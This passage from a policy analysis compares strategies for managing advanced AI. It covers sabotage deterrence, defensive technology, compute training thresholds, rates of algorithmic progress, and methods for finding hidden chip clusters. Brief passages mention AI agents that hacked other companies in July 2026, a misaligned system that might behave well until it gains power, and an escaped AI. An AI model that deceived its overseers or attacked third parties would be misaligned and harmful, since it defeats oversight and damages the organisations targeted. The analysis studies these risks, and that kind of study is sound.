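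Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses what kept the Cold War stable. Each side knew at the time that a first strike would fail because the other could always hit back. Under MAIM, both sides would be permanently ready to strike first. In their 2025 critique, he and his RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect other governments to accept this view as they understand superintelligence better, just as they came to accept MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that comparisons with MAD are misplaced, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation and has to last only some years, until states can build something more stable.

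This answers the complaint that MAIM lacks the features of MAD, but it does not address the risk that the target retaliates, since a government under attack may not accept that the attacker acted in self-defence. The risk of war depends largely on how far a state would have to escalate to stop a project, and it may be tolerable if hidden cyberattacks are enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is broadly sympathetic to MAIM, warns that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. States would then have only missiles to threaten with, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

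### How likely it is to happen

Delaney estimates the chance that deterrence would work if the United States led and China made the threats. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

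Delaney offers the figures as personal judgements, and they are not independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. Still, an estimate of one in four from someone who finds the logic of MAIM fairly strong suggests that MAIM is not the default that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes. Delaney's definition of success is also modest, since a six-month delay is far shorter than the many years Lifland thinks alignment requires. Delaney says the delay could be much longer, but that would probably need an agreement both sides could verify.

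Whether MAIM is desirable is a separate question, and Delaney thinks the answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment without extra time, and how one feels about sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless without a long pause might accept a real risk of war to get one.

### The case for protecting data centres instead

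The main proposals of 2026 instead aim to prevent sabotage. Mazarr, writing after the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja, suggests a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Since neither would fully trust the promise, the United States would also watch China's progress, keep up with it, and hide, disperse and fortify its own data centres. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry harder to disrupt. The July agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national policy of deterring theft and sabotage of American AI through threats such as economic sanctions.

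These measures would weaken the mutual vulnerability that MAIM relies on. Hendrycks and Khoja had already warned that a secretive, heavily fortified race would cause panic, and a government that saw its rival burying data centres might well suspect the worst. Mazarr has reason to be less worried, because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, at different times in different fields, so no country ever gains a sudden and complete advantage. If he is right, no moment will justify an attack.

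He expected the more immediate danger to be a series of smaller crises, some caused by AI systems acting on their own, and thought these might begin within months. The attacks by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fit that forecast. His view of gradual progress is harder to reconcile with the recent acceleration that Amodei describes. If that acceleration continues, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability, which is the situation MAIM was designed for.

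*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers what the leading country could do. Other governments may start a preventive war because they fear that the United States would use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so the United States could lower the risk by showing that it would not. It would have to make this commitment believable, as MacAskill's coalition would with its promise to respect outsiders' sovereignty. Delaney suggests that American developers could train their models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit.

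## Building defences and keeping AI widely available

A halt, a single consortium, a slowdown and the threat of sabotage would all limit who can build the most capable AI. Defensive acceleration (d/acc), the approach Vitalik Buterin favours, would focus on protecting the people and computers an attacker might target. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University also want governments to prepare to withstand harm instead of trying to keep AI scarce. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society slowly, as electricity did. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues would keep some controls on AI but add more protection, because they expect the controls to weaken as more people become able to train advanced models.

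### The defences Buterin would speed up

Buterin thinks AI could be dangerous. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he cites a survey in which machine-learning researchers gave, on average, a 5–10% chance that AI would kill everyone. But he is reluctant to slow technology in general, because he thinks even a decade of delay does enormous harm. He would rather inventors and funders choose which technologies advance first.

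That choice depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking or protecting is cheaper for a given technology. Geography can have the same effect. Buterin thinks mountains help explain how Switzerland stayed independent with so little central power. He looks for inventions that would favour defenders in four areas:

- *Biological.* Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light and wastewater testing would slow an outbreak. Within a month of its start, people around the world would have a vaccine that local laboratories could make from published instructions.
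- *Cyber.* Phones would contain separate security chips, and operating systems would isolate programs from each other. Cryptographic proofs would let people show that they are citizens of a country without revealing their names.
- *Physical.* Communities would be able to keep going when long supply chains fail, which Buterin expects to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.
- *Informational.* He admires Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users from across the political spectrum approve them, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

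The biological defences would work best in combination. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others, and filtered air cuts that to two. If 60% of people then avoid passing the virus on, by wearing masks or staying at home when a tester detects it, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. Buterin imagines something like this in 2042, with no lockdowns or compulsory vaccination.

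### Why he wants no single controller

Buterin wants these defences to work without a central authority, partly because the authority might be the source of the danger. He gives the example of Covid, saying that research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Households that can test their own air don't have to wait for an official body to correct its mistake.

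Buterin has a similar objection to MAGIC, the proposed consortium, which he thinks would naturally become a minimal world government if it succeeded. In nine small online polls, he asked his followers whether they would prefer one group to have a ten-year monopoly on advanced AI or everyone to wait ten years. Most chose to wait in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them. His followers don't represent the public, and their answer supports a halt at least as much as it supports d/acc. Buterin also wonders whether a ban on extremely advanced AI, with open release of everything else, might be more popular than licensing.

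Some opponents of an AI monopoly hope that many competing AIs would keep each other in check, but Buterin doubts that this balance would last. On the Ethereum blockchain, the share of the network running the most popular software fell from above 70% to below 45% only because people worked to reduce it. An AI that could improve itself might pull ahead very quickly, and he thinks nothing could restore the balance once AIs were more powerful than people. d/acc therefore relies on no single actor pulling far ahead, an assumption Buterin himself considers doubtful. His long-term answer is to connect human brains to computers so that people can keep up, which would help only if it becomes possible before superintelligence is built.

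### Liability and the soft pause

The objection Buterin found most compelling, from the AI safety community, was that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to build all these defences, and governments must also slow the dangerous work. His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), accepts this and offers two fallbacks.

One is legal liability for the damage an AI causes. Buterin would start with users, because they decide what the AI does. Users would then want tools that follow instructions closely, which he considers safer than AI that acts on its own. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider liability for developers and for companies that offer AI as a service. More unusually, he suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it while causing a disaster. Hospitals and power companies would then have a reason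 to improve their security.

Buterin prefers liability to rules based on training cost, which go out of date. SB-1047, a 2024 California bill, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. However, liability would do little to deter armies, which he thinks are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, because they are largely immune from lawsuits. The threat of damages is also a weak deterrent if the disaster would leave no courts to award them.

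If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to impose a "soft pause", cutting the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Governments could require owners to register industrial AI hardware and prove where it is. In a more advanced version, manufacturers would build a security chip into each new machine, and the machine would stop unless it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would be identical for every machine, so nobody could shut down one country's data centres and spare another's. Laptops and other consumer devices would be exempt.

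This fallback relies on control of hardware much as the treaties do. Plan A's chips would also need regular encrypted messages to keep running, and the MIRI agreement would have inspectors find every cluster larger than 16 H100s. Buterin's scheme is less intrusive, because owners could use their chips freely until an emergency, and it could still work if it missed a few per cent of the world's compute. But chips already in use would lack the security device, so governments would have to find them first. Scher and colleagues warn that owners can probably evade technical controls on chips whose locations are unknown by refusing to update the firmware, the software built into the hardware. Buterin's scheme also gives central bodies more power than d/acc usually allows. Because machines need all three signatures, any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI.

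A soft pause would weaken fairly quickly. A 90% cut leaves a tenth of the compute. If algorithms kept improving by a factor of three each year, after two years that tenth could do about 90% of what the whole supply could do at the start. After a 99% cut, the figure would be about 9%. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during the pause, since researchers need chips for their experiments. Even so, Buterin calls both fallbacks "temporary stopgaps" and expects that in about five years a laptop will do what takes a supercomputer today. He thinks a delay of a year or two is still worth having, because people achieve far more in an emergency than when they feel safe.

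### Resilience instead of scarcity

Bernardi and colleagues trace the path from a new AI system to its harmful effects. Somebody develops the system, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Training limits and release rules act on development and spread. Adaptation, as they define it, acts on the later steps and takes as given which systems exist and who has them. For example, defending a power grid against hackers who use AI doesn't depend on knowing which model they use. Governments could agree to prosecute offenders across borders, so that fewer people try. Grid operators could use AI to block intrusions, and keep spare equipment so that engineers can restore power quickly.

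*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* presents these measures as a complement to controls on AI. The main reason it gives is the falling cost of training. GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company, Mosaic, offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A later paper, *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), proposes ways to measure how well a society could cope with shocks from advanced AI. Governments would need a framework like this because judging whether a country's hospitals are ready for an attack is much harder than counting chips.

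Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject most attempts to keep AI scarce. They argue that a model often cannot detect misuse. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the user works in marketing or wants to steal a password. They would instead rely on email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which already work against human criminals. They also think scarcity creates new dangers. If most applications depend on a few models, a flaw in one model affects every application that uses it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many computers ran it.

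### When slow adoption helps the attacker

In slides on *AI as Normal Technology* for the World Bank, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new ability changes much. This slow adoption supports his and Kapoor's confidence about accidents and misalignment, since an AI system would have to do well at minor tasks before anybody trusted it with important ones. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. A misaligned system might behave well in minor tasks until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

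*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) acknowledges that misuse differs from accidents. Attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so the paper's argument about misuse rests on the offence-defence balance rather than on slow adoption. This is a problem for the argument because defenders usually do have to wait. A hospital must find money for new software, test it and train its staff, while a criminal gang can download a model in an afternoon. Slow adoption therefore gives attackers an advantage, even though it makes accidents less likely.

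The proposal from Bernardi and colleagues depends on slow diffusion in another way, because society can adapt in advance only if enough time passes between when a dangerous ability is created and when it spreads. Like the proposals from Buterin and from Narayanan and Kapoor, it also requires defenders to have AI roughly as good as the attackers'. Strong defences on a hospital network would do little against a developer, or an escaped AI, that was years ahead of everyone else.

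### A worked example with a time lag

Suppose a leading company's new model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs water systems. Six months later, anyone can download a model with the same ability. Water companies start repairs as soon as the first model appears, but need 12 months to finish. Attackers then have six months to exploit the flaws, even though the repairs eventually fix all of them.

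Exposure lasts from the month the attack ability spreads until the month defensive work is finished, so its length depends on when that work starts and how long it takes. If the work is finished before the attack ability spreads, there is no exposure.

| Situation | Attack ability spreads | Defensive work starts | Defence is complete | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Month 6 | Month 0 | Month 12 | 6 |
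| Thieves steal the model at once | Month 0 | Month 0 | Month 12 | 12 |
| Defenders wait for the ability to spread | Month 6 | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 |
| AI halves the time repairs take | Month 6 | Month 0 | Month 6 | 0 |
| Restrictions delay the spread | Month 12 | Month 0 | Month 12 | 0 |

If the chance of a catastrophic attack is 2% in each month of exposure, the total risk is about 11% over six months and about 22% over twelve. Steady repairs would reduce ordinary crime, because half the water companies would be safe by month 6, but the repairs would do less to stop an attacker who needs only one vulnerable target.

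The pace of AI progress matters as much as the length of each gap between a new attack ability and the defence against it. If a new attack ability appears every two years, a six-month gap leaves society exposed a quarter of the time. If one appears every six months, the same gap leaves society exposed all the time, even though defences eventually catch up with each ability.

### Whether defence can catch up

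Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would be enough, because some weapons may always favour the attacker and defences against others may arrive too late. They expect AI to be able to attack critical computer systems before it has finished securing them, even if all of those systems can eventually be secured. They add that superintelligence might produce new kinds of weapon, perhaps using nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation.

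The defenders' best answer is to start before month 0. Air filters don't have to be designed for a particular virus, so governments can install them years before anyone engineers a new virus. Besides information, a bioterrorist has to obtain materials and equipment and develop practical skills. Narayanan and Kapoor would put obstacles at each of these steps now, for instance by screening orders for synthetic biology. In computing, defenders have better access to their own systems than outsiders do. Automated tools have found software flaws faster than people for years, and although anybody could download them, they came to be used mainly for defence.

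Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restrictions gain very little time. They estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so society will soon need the defences anyway. This is a good argument against relying on export controls or licences, but a weaker one against the MIRI agreement, which would stop the most advanced models from improving and so leave fewer new abilities to spread. And in the worked example, a delay of a few months was enough to close the gap.

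Buterin told 80,000 Hours that strong defences in some areas can compensate for an attacker's advantage in another. That may be true of conventional war, but secure computers seem unlikely to protect anyone from an engineered virus. His historical examples have a similar weakness. London cleaned up its air after the Great Smog of 1952, and governments agreed to protect the ozone layer, but both problems left people alive and with time to correct them. Nobody can build a specific defence against a weapon that nobody has thought of, though general precautions such as spare food and backup power might help, depending on the weapon.

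### Cyber defence in 2026

AI has recently helped both sides in computer security. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) starts from the premise that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs, and that standard defences are no longer sufficient. OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies in July, showing what such attacks could look like. Two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that AI might temporarily upset the balance between offence and defence, and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk.

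The most encouraging result for defenders is in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a particular property. Unlike tests, which can try only some of the possible inputs, a proof can cover all of them within stated limits. Proofs used to take too much work for most software. According to Anthropic, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In December 2025, Willison (2025) reported a prediction by Martin Kleppmann that AI would bring the method into mainstream use.

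Ten months later, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries, which are collections of code that many programs share, came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. The proofs were 180 million lines long (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

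The proofs span many libraries, but their guarantees are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 specific ways of running the code, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V processor. Within those limits, the program will finish without crashing or misusing memory. Most servers use other processors. The proofs also do not show that a program does what its users want, and they cannot stop an employee from giving away a password.

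Still, this is strong evidence that AI can speed up defence. One repair to a shared library can protect everyone who installs it. The remaining delay is in installation, where hospitals and small government agencies are slowest. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience* treats widely used programs under 200,000 lines as the safer targets for verification, provided there is a concrete plan for getting people to adopt the verified code. It recommends other measures when programs are larger or deadlines are shorter.

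Developers can also give defenders more time. Willison reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to security researchers under Project Glasswing. In the worked example, this kind of restriction delays the spread of the attack ability while defensive work goes ahead. It also creates, on a small scale, the scarcity that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, though they call the project important and accept that restricting access may help in the short run. The events of 2026 suggest that defenders may well win in computing, but they also support Scher and colleagues' prediction that a dangerous period will come first.

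### Biological defence

There is much less evidence that defence can keep up in biology. Buterin's 2025 essay reports progress on open-source vaccines and growing interest in clean indoor air, but these fall far short of being able to produce a vaccine within a month. His 2023 essay describes parts of an attack as already easy, since a person could design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the product within five days. Because nobody can tell from a virus who made it, the threat of punishment may not deter its maker.

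Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an attack takes many steps, but their 2026 essay includes no test results showing that obstacles at those steps would stop a capable group. They do propose a useful test, in which trusted experts would try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help and report any gaps. Until governments have run such tests widely, the objection from Scher and colleagues is hardest to answer in biology. A model can spread around the world in hours, while fitting better ventilation in millions of buildings would take years.

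Governments could have started this work long ago, but most haven't. Narayanan and Kapoor think one reason is that resilience requires many agencies and legislatures to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by order. They admit that the US federal government is bad at this kind of cooperation. Their plan doesn't require a treaty with China, but it relies on thousands of organisations acting competently, which is also a large assumption.

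### The risk of open access

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies by whether they would still help if superintelligence arrived. Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks would help either way. Open release of models and competition between developers would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

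A government would find it difficult to change course, because it could stop future releases but not recall copies people had already downloaded. This is the main practical conflict with a halt. Scher and colleagues call defensive technology a noble aim and object only to relying on it, so air filters and verified software would fit easily within their treaty. A government unsure about superintelligence could build those defences now while keeping the weights of the most capable models closed, which is roughly what *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends for models with expert virology skills.

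## How much compute danger requires, and whether hidden chips can be found

Keeping a model's weights closed helps only while others cannot afford to train an equivalent model. How long that lasts depends on how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. The proposals to ban large training runs differ on that amount by a factor of a thousand.

### What each threshold assumes

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international rules on AI. Four of them include a training threshold: the MIRI agreement, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, and two plans from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Three of these four also limit the size of clusters. The table converts those limits into H100s running at their top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

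| Proposal | Approval or licence needed above | Ban above | Cluster limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | None | 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence above 100 H100s, ban above 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence above 1,000 H100s, ban above 100,000 |

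A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP makes sense if danger might begin just above the models people already use, and if setting the limit too high is a much worse mistake than setting it too low. The leading models of 2025 exceeded that limit. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time an agreement takes effect, 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a more capable model than it does today, possibly a much more capable one. Even their limit therefore depends on there being some margin between current models and dangerous ones.

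The 10²⁵ figure is less firm than the table suggests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions it as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, while Koopmanschap and Barten classify it as a ban. A ban at that level would assume that danger begins at about the training compute of GPT-4. The proposal mainly argues for using compute as a measure, because tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, whereas regulators can calculate the size of a training run before it starts.

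A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP implies that the danger starts above the scale of the largest models of early 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the first model known to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Supporters of the 10²⁷ limit must believe either that models of this size are not catastrophically dangerous or that licensing can keep them safe.

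Miotti's proposed compute limit has risen a thousandfold. His 2023 treaty would have banned GPT-4, but *A Narrow Path* would let a developer train a model of that size with a licence. Better algorithms should have lowered the limit over those two years. The increase looks more like a change to fit what companies had already built than a new estimate of where danger begins.

### How long a forbidden run would take

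A threshold matters to inspectors mainly because it determines how many chips they have to look for and how quickly. The next table assumes each H100 runs at half its top speed, or 5 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 40 years | 4,000 years |
| 100 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years | 630 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 7.6 months | 63 years |
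| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 7.6 months |
| 1,000,000 | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

Real runs often use the chips less efficiently, and a faster number format can double their speed, so these times could be off by a factor of about two. The differences between the columns are much larger. With 10,000 H100s, a developer could break the MIRI limit within three days but would need more than six years to break Aguirre's.

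Limits on cluster size are a second defence. Under *A Narrow Path*, the largest legal cluster would take about six years to reach the banned amount of training, which leaves inspectors plenty of time to notice. Aguirre's plan has the same training threshold, but its largest legal cluster would reach it in less than eight months, giving governments much less warning.

### How fast the requirement falls

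If better algorithms cut the necessary compute threefold each year, the gap between a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP and one at 10²⁴ equals about 6.3 years of progress. A capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, the level of the MIRI ban, would need only 10²² after about 4.2 years. Anyone could then train it without approval on 16 unmonitored H100s in about two weeks.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which used models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training. Several later estimates are close to it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a rate of about 3.5 from the relationship between training compute and the length of tasks that models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families can complete. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the cost of running models to reach a given benchmark score,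 which has fallen five- to tenfold a year. It attributes about a factor of three to algorithms, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, notes that two such estimates closely match Amodei's 2025 guess of about four. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sources do not all measure the same thing. The price data reflect the cost of using a model, whereas a training threshold depends on the cost of creating one.

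Estimates that use newer models and include some post-training tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many benchmarks into a single scale to compare models from different years. Its main method gives a factor of six a year, and two other methods give ten and twenty.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher, estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. For each level, it draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median of these lines gives a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gives 60. After considering other evidence, Scher estimates a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.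 Scher's own treaty assumes a factor of three.

The newest broad estimate is in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. Its author, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gives a best guess of a factor of ten a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, an index of the group's work up to September 2026, lists no later estimate. All these figures predate the acceleration that Amodei noticed in the summer of 2026.

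Small differences in the yearly rate have large effects on how long a threshold lasts:

| Yearly fall in required compute | From 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP | From 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | From 10²⁷ FLOP to a one-year run on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10 years | 6.6 years | 2.7 years |
| 3× | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 20 months |
| 10× | 3 years | 2 years | 10 months |
| 20× | 2.3 years | 18 months | 7 months |
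| 60× | 20 months | 13 months | 5 months |

At the rate of progress Scher now expects, the MIRI agreement's buffer between banned and unmonitored training would last a year and a half unless the treaty's research restrictions slowed that progress. This strengthens his case for restricting research but makes the chip limits much less dependable on their own.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Researchers have few good data points. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models reach the top score on benchmarks too quickly for any one benchmark to track progress over a decade. With only a handful of models at each level of capability, a single release can produce an absurd estimate. In Ho's example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million,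 in a year.

Statistical models have a different weakness. One of Ho's papers assumed that every company had equally good algorithms at any given time, which he admits is false. Parker Whitfill calculated that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower after correcting for this. Scher's estimate leaves out many proprietary models because outsiders don't know how much compute they used. In comments on the LessWrong version of the post, he acknowledged this weakness but thought it would usually make the estimate too low.

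The cause of the savings is also unclear. Ho points out that a tenfold yearly improvement would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, though their designs are not very different. He thinks better training data explains much of the gain. Some of that data comes from larger models, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and needed about 3% of the original's training compute.

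Distillation lets a small developer cheaply copy an ability that somebody else has paid to create, but it does not by itself let the copy surpass the original. Scher calls this kind of improvement catch-up progress, and it is the right measure for misuse. If a leading company trains a model that can attack power grids, the catch-up rate indicates how soon a much poorer group could train an equivalent. The rate is less useful for predicting the first superintelligence, which nobody can copy until it exists. A plan aimed at misuse should therefore assume a faster fall in the compute required than a plan aimed only at superintelligence.

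Other savings appear only in large training runs. In one experiment that Ho describes, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds at larger scales, a small hidden cluster would gain less from new algorithms than the headline rates suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10²³.

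Limits on compute might also slow the search for better algorithms. The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* implies that halving compute growth would halve the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. Ho suspects that compute is a serious bottleneck, though he notes that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. A halt would probably slow the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, but nobody has measured by how much.

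### How many chips are unaccounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems. Inspectors have to stop known data centres from breaking the rules, make sure every new chip goes to a known data centre, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

They expect inspectors to be able to monitor known sites even if dangerous runs become small, because inspectors can cut the power when they are unsure what the chips are doing. They also expect that new chips can still be tracked, since TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the necessary lithography machines. In the worst case, governments could halt chip production.

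Finding undeclared chips gets harder as the amount of compute needed for dangerous AI falls. If governments track all new chips, they have to search for undeclared ones only once, when the agreement begins. But any chips they miss become more useful each time algorithms improve.

Public records cover most of the world's chips. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. About 1.1 million of the others were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners Epoch could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. A million H100s in one place could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 23 days, though it is very unlikely that anyone has gathered all the untraced chips together.

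A chip's owner may be known even when its location is not. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres would give an inspector starting from public information the locations of only about 15% of the chips. The catalogue was never meant to be complete, and a government could ask the owners where the rest are.

Smuggling can make sales records an unreliable guide to where chips are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. The Chinese government may know where these chips are and could declare them under a treaty, but American officials could not use export records to check whether the declaration was complete.

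### What satellites and power records can reveal

Satellites can reliably identify ordinary data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use around 10 megawatts. The main clue is the cooling equipment, because a building of that size would not normally need so much. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 nothing distinctive is visible from above. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, but they need permission to enter a country's airspace, and their pictures also show only the outside of the building.

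Electricity records are similarly limited, since a power company's records could not identify a small AI cluster without other evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough for inspectors to visit. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, about the demand of 100 H100s, but millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount.

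The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because it relies on a single test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every facility above 10 megawatts and missed every one below, but the sample included only four below that size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, especially if they combine images with informants, building permits and sales records.

The figure also depends on nobody trying to hide the facility. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. If a ban were set at 10²⁷ FLOP, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would take more than six years to reach the threshold, while one of 100,000 would take under eight months.

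Their study also does not consider legal barriers to inspections, how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement, or what governments would do after finding a violation. It excludes consumer graphics cards as well. These omissions mostly make detection look more useful than it would be in practice, though the lack of data from intelligence agencies may make it look less useful.

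### Plan A's estimate for a covert project

Plan A estimates that governments would miss only about 1.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. But public records connect only about 78% of chips to an owner, so Plan A depends on government powers to compel disclosure and inspect buildings. Such a low miss rate seems achievable for chips in large data centres, but the smuggling figures suggest it would be much harder to confirm for China.

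The scenario assumes that a covert project might have about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when the world has around 200 million. Running its chips at half their peak speed, such a project could perform 10²⁷ FLOP of training in about 46 days. It would therefore exceed every threshold in the first table within two months. Yet the Plan A team expects it to need more than a decade to become decisive.

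The two claims are compatible only if one very large training run would not be decisive. Plan A assumes that a project also needs many years of experiments, using huge amounts of compute, before AI can rapidly improve itself. Larsen thinks a tenth of the compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, close to the factor of five in Davidson's calculation, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

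A rough calculation shows how much the covert project's timeline depends on that rule. In the scenario, about half the world's compute goes to AI R&D, so the project would have 1/200 as much compute for that work as everyone else combined. If an intelligence explosion would take a year with everyone else's R&D compute, the project would need about 60 years, or between 18 and 120 across Larsen's range. If it would take only three months, the central estimate falls to 15 years and the lowest to four and a half. The calculation applies an estimate for a tenfold cut in compute to a 200-fold cut, and it assumes that the project works entirely alone.

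A real project might get help from published algorithms, stolen model weights or training on the outputs of legal models (distillation). Larsen says it is fairly important to Plan A that governments can eventually agree on whether they can prevent weight theft, and he asks for better ways to limit what a covert project could gain from distillation. He calls the modelling uncertain and says members of his team had different intuitions about it. An estimate of more than a decade is plausible for an isolated project but looks optimistic for one that starts with stolen expert-level weights.

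Hidden chips would be more dangerous during a halt. Under Plan A, legal developers keep improving their models and building data centres, so a covert project with a fixed number of chips falls further behind. Under the MIRI agreement, legal developers stop advancing, so even a slow covert project would eventually overtake them.

### Training across many sites

All the detection limits above apply to a single building. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every small step, so developers connect them with very fast links and usually keep them together. Newer methods let separate groups of chips combine their results less often, over slower connections. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could do roughly the work of one site with 10,000, minus some loss of efficiency. Satellites can reliably find the single large site but not the ten smaller ones.

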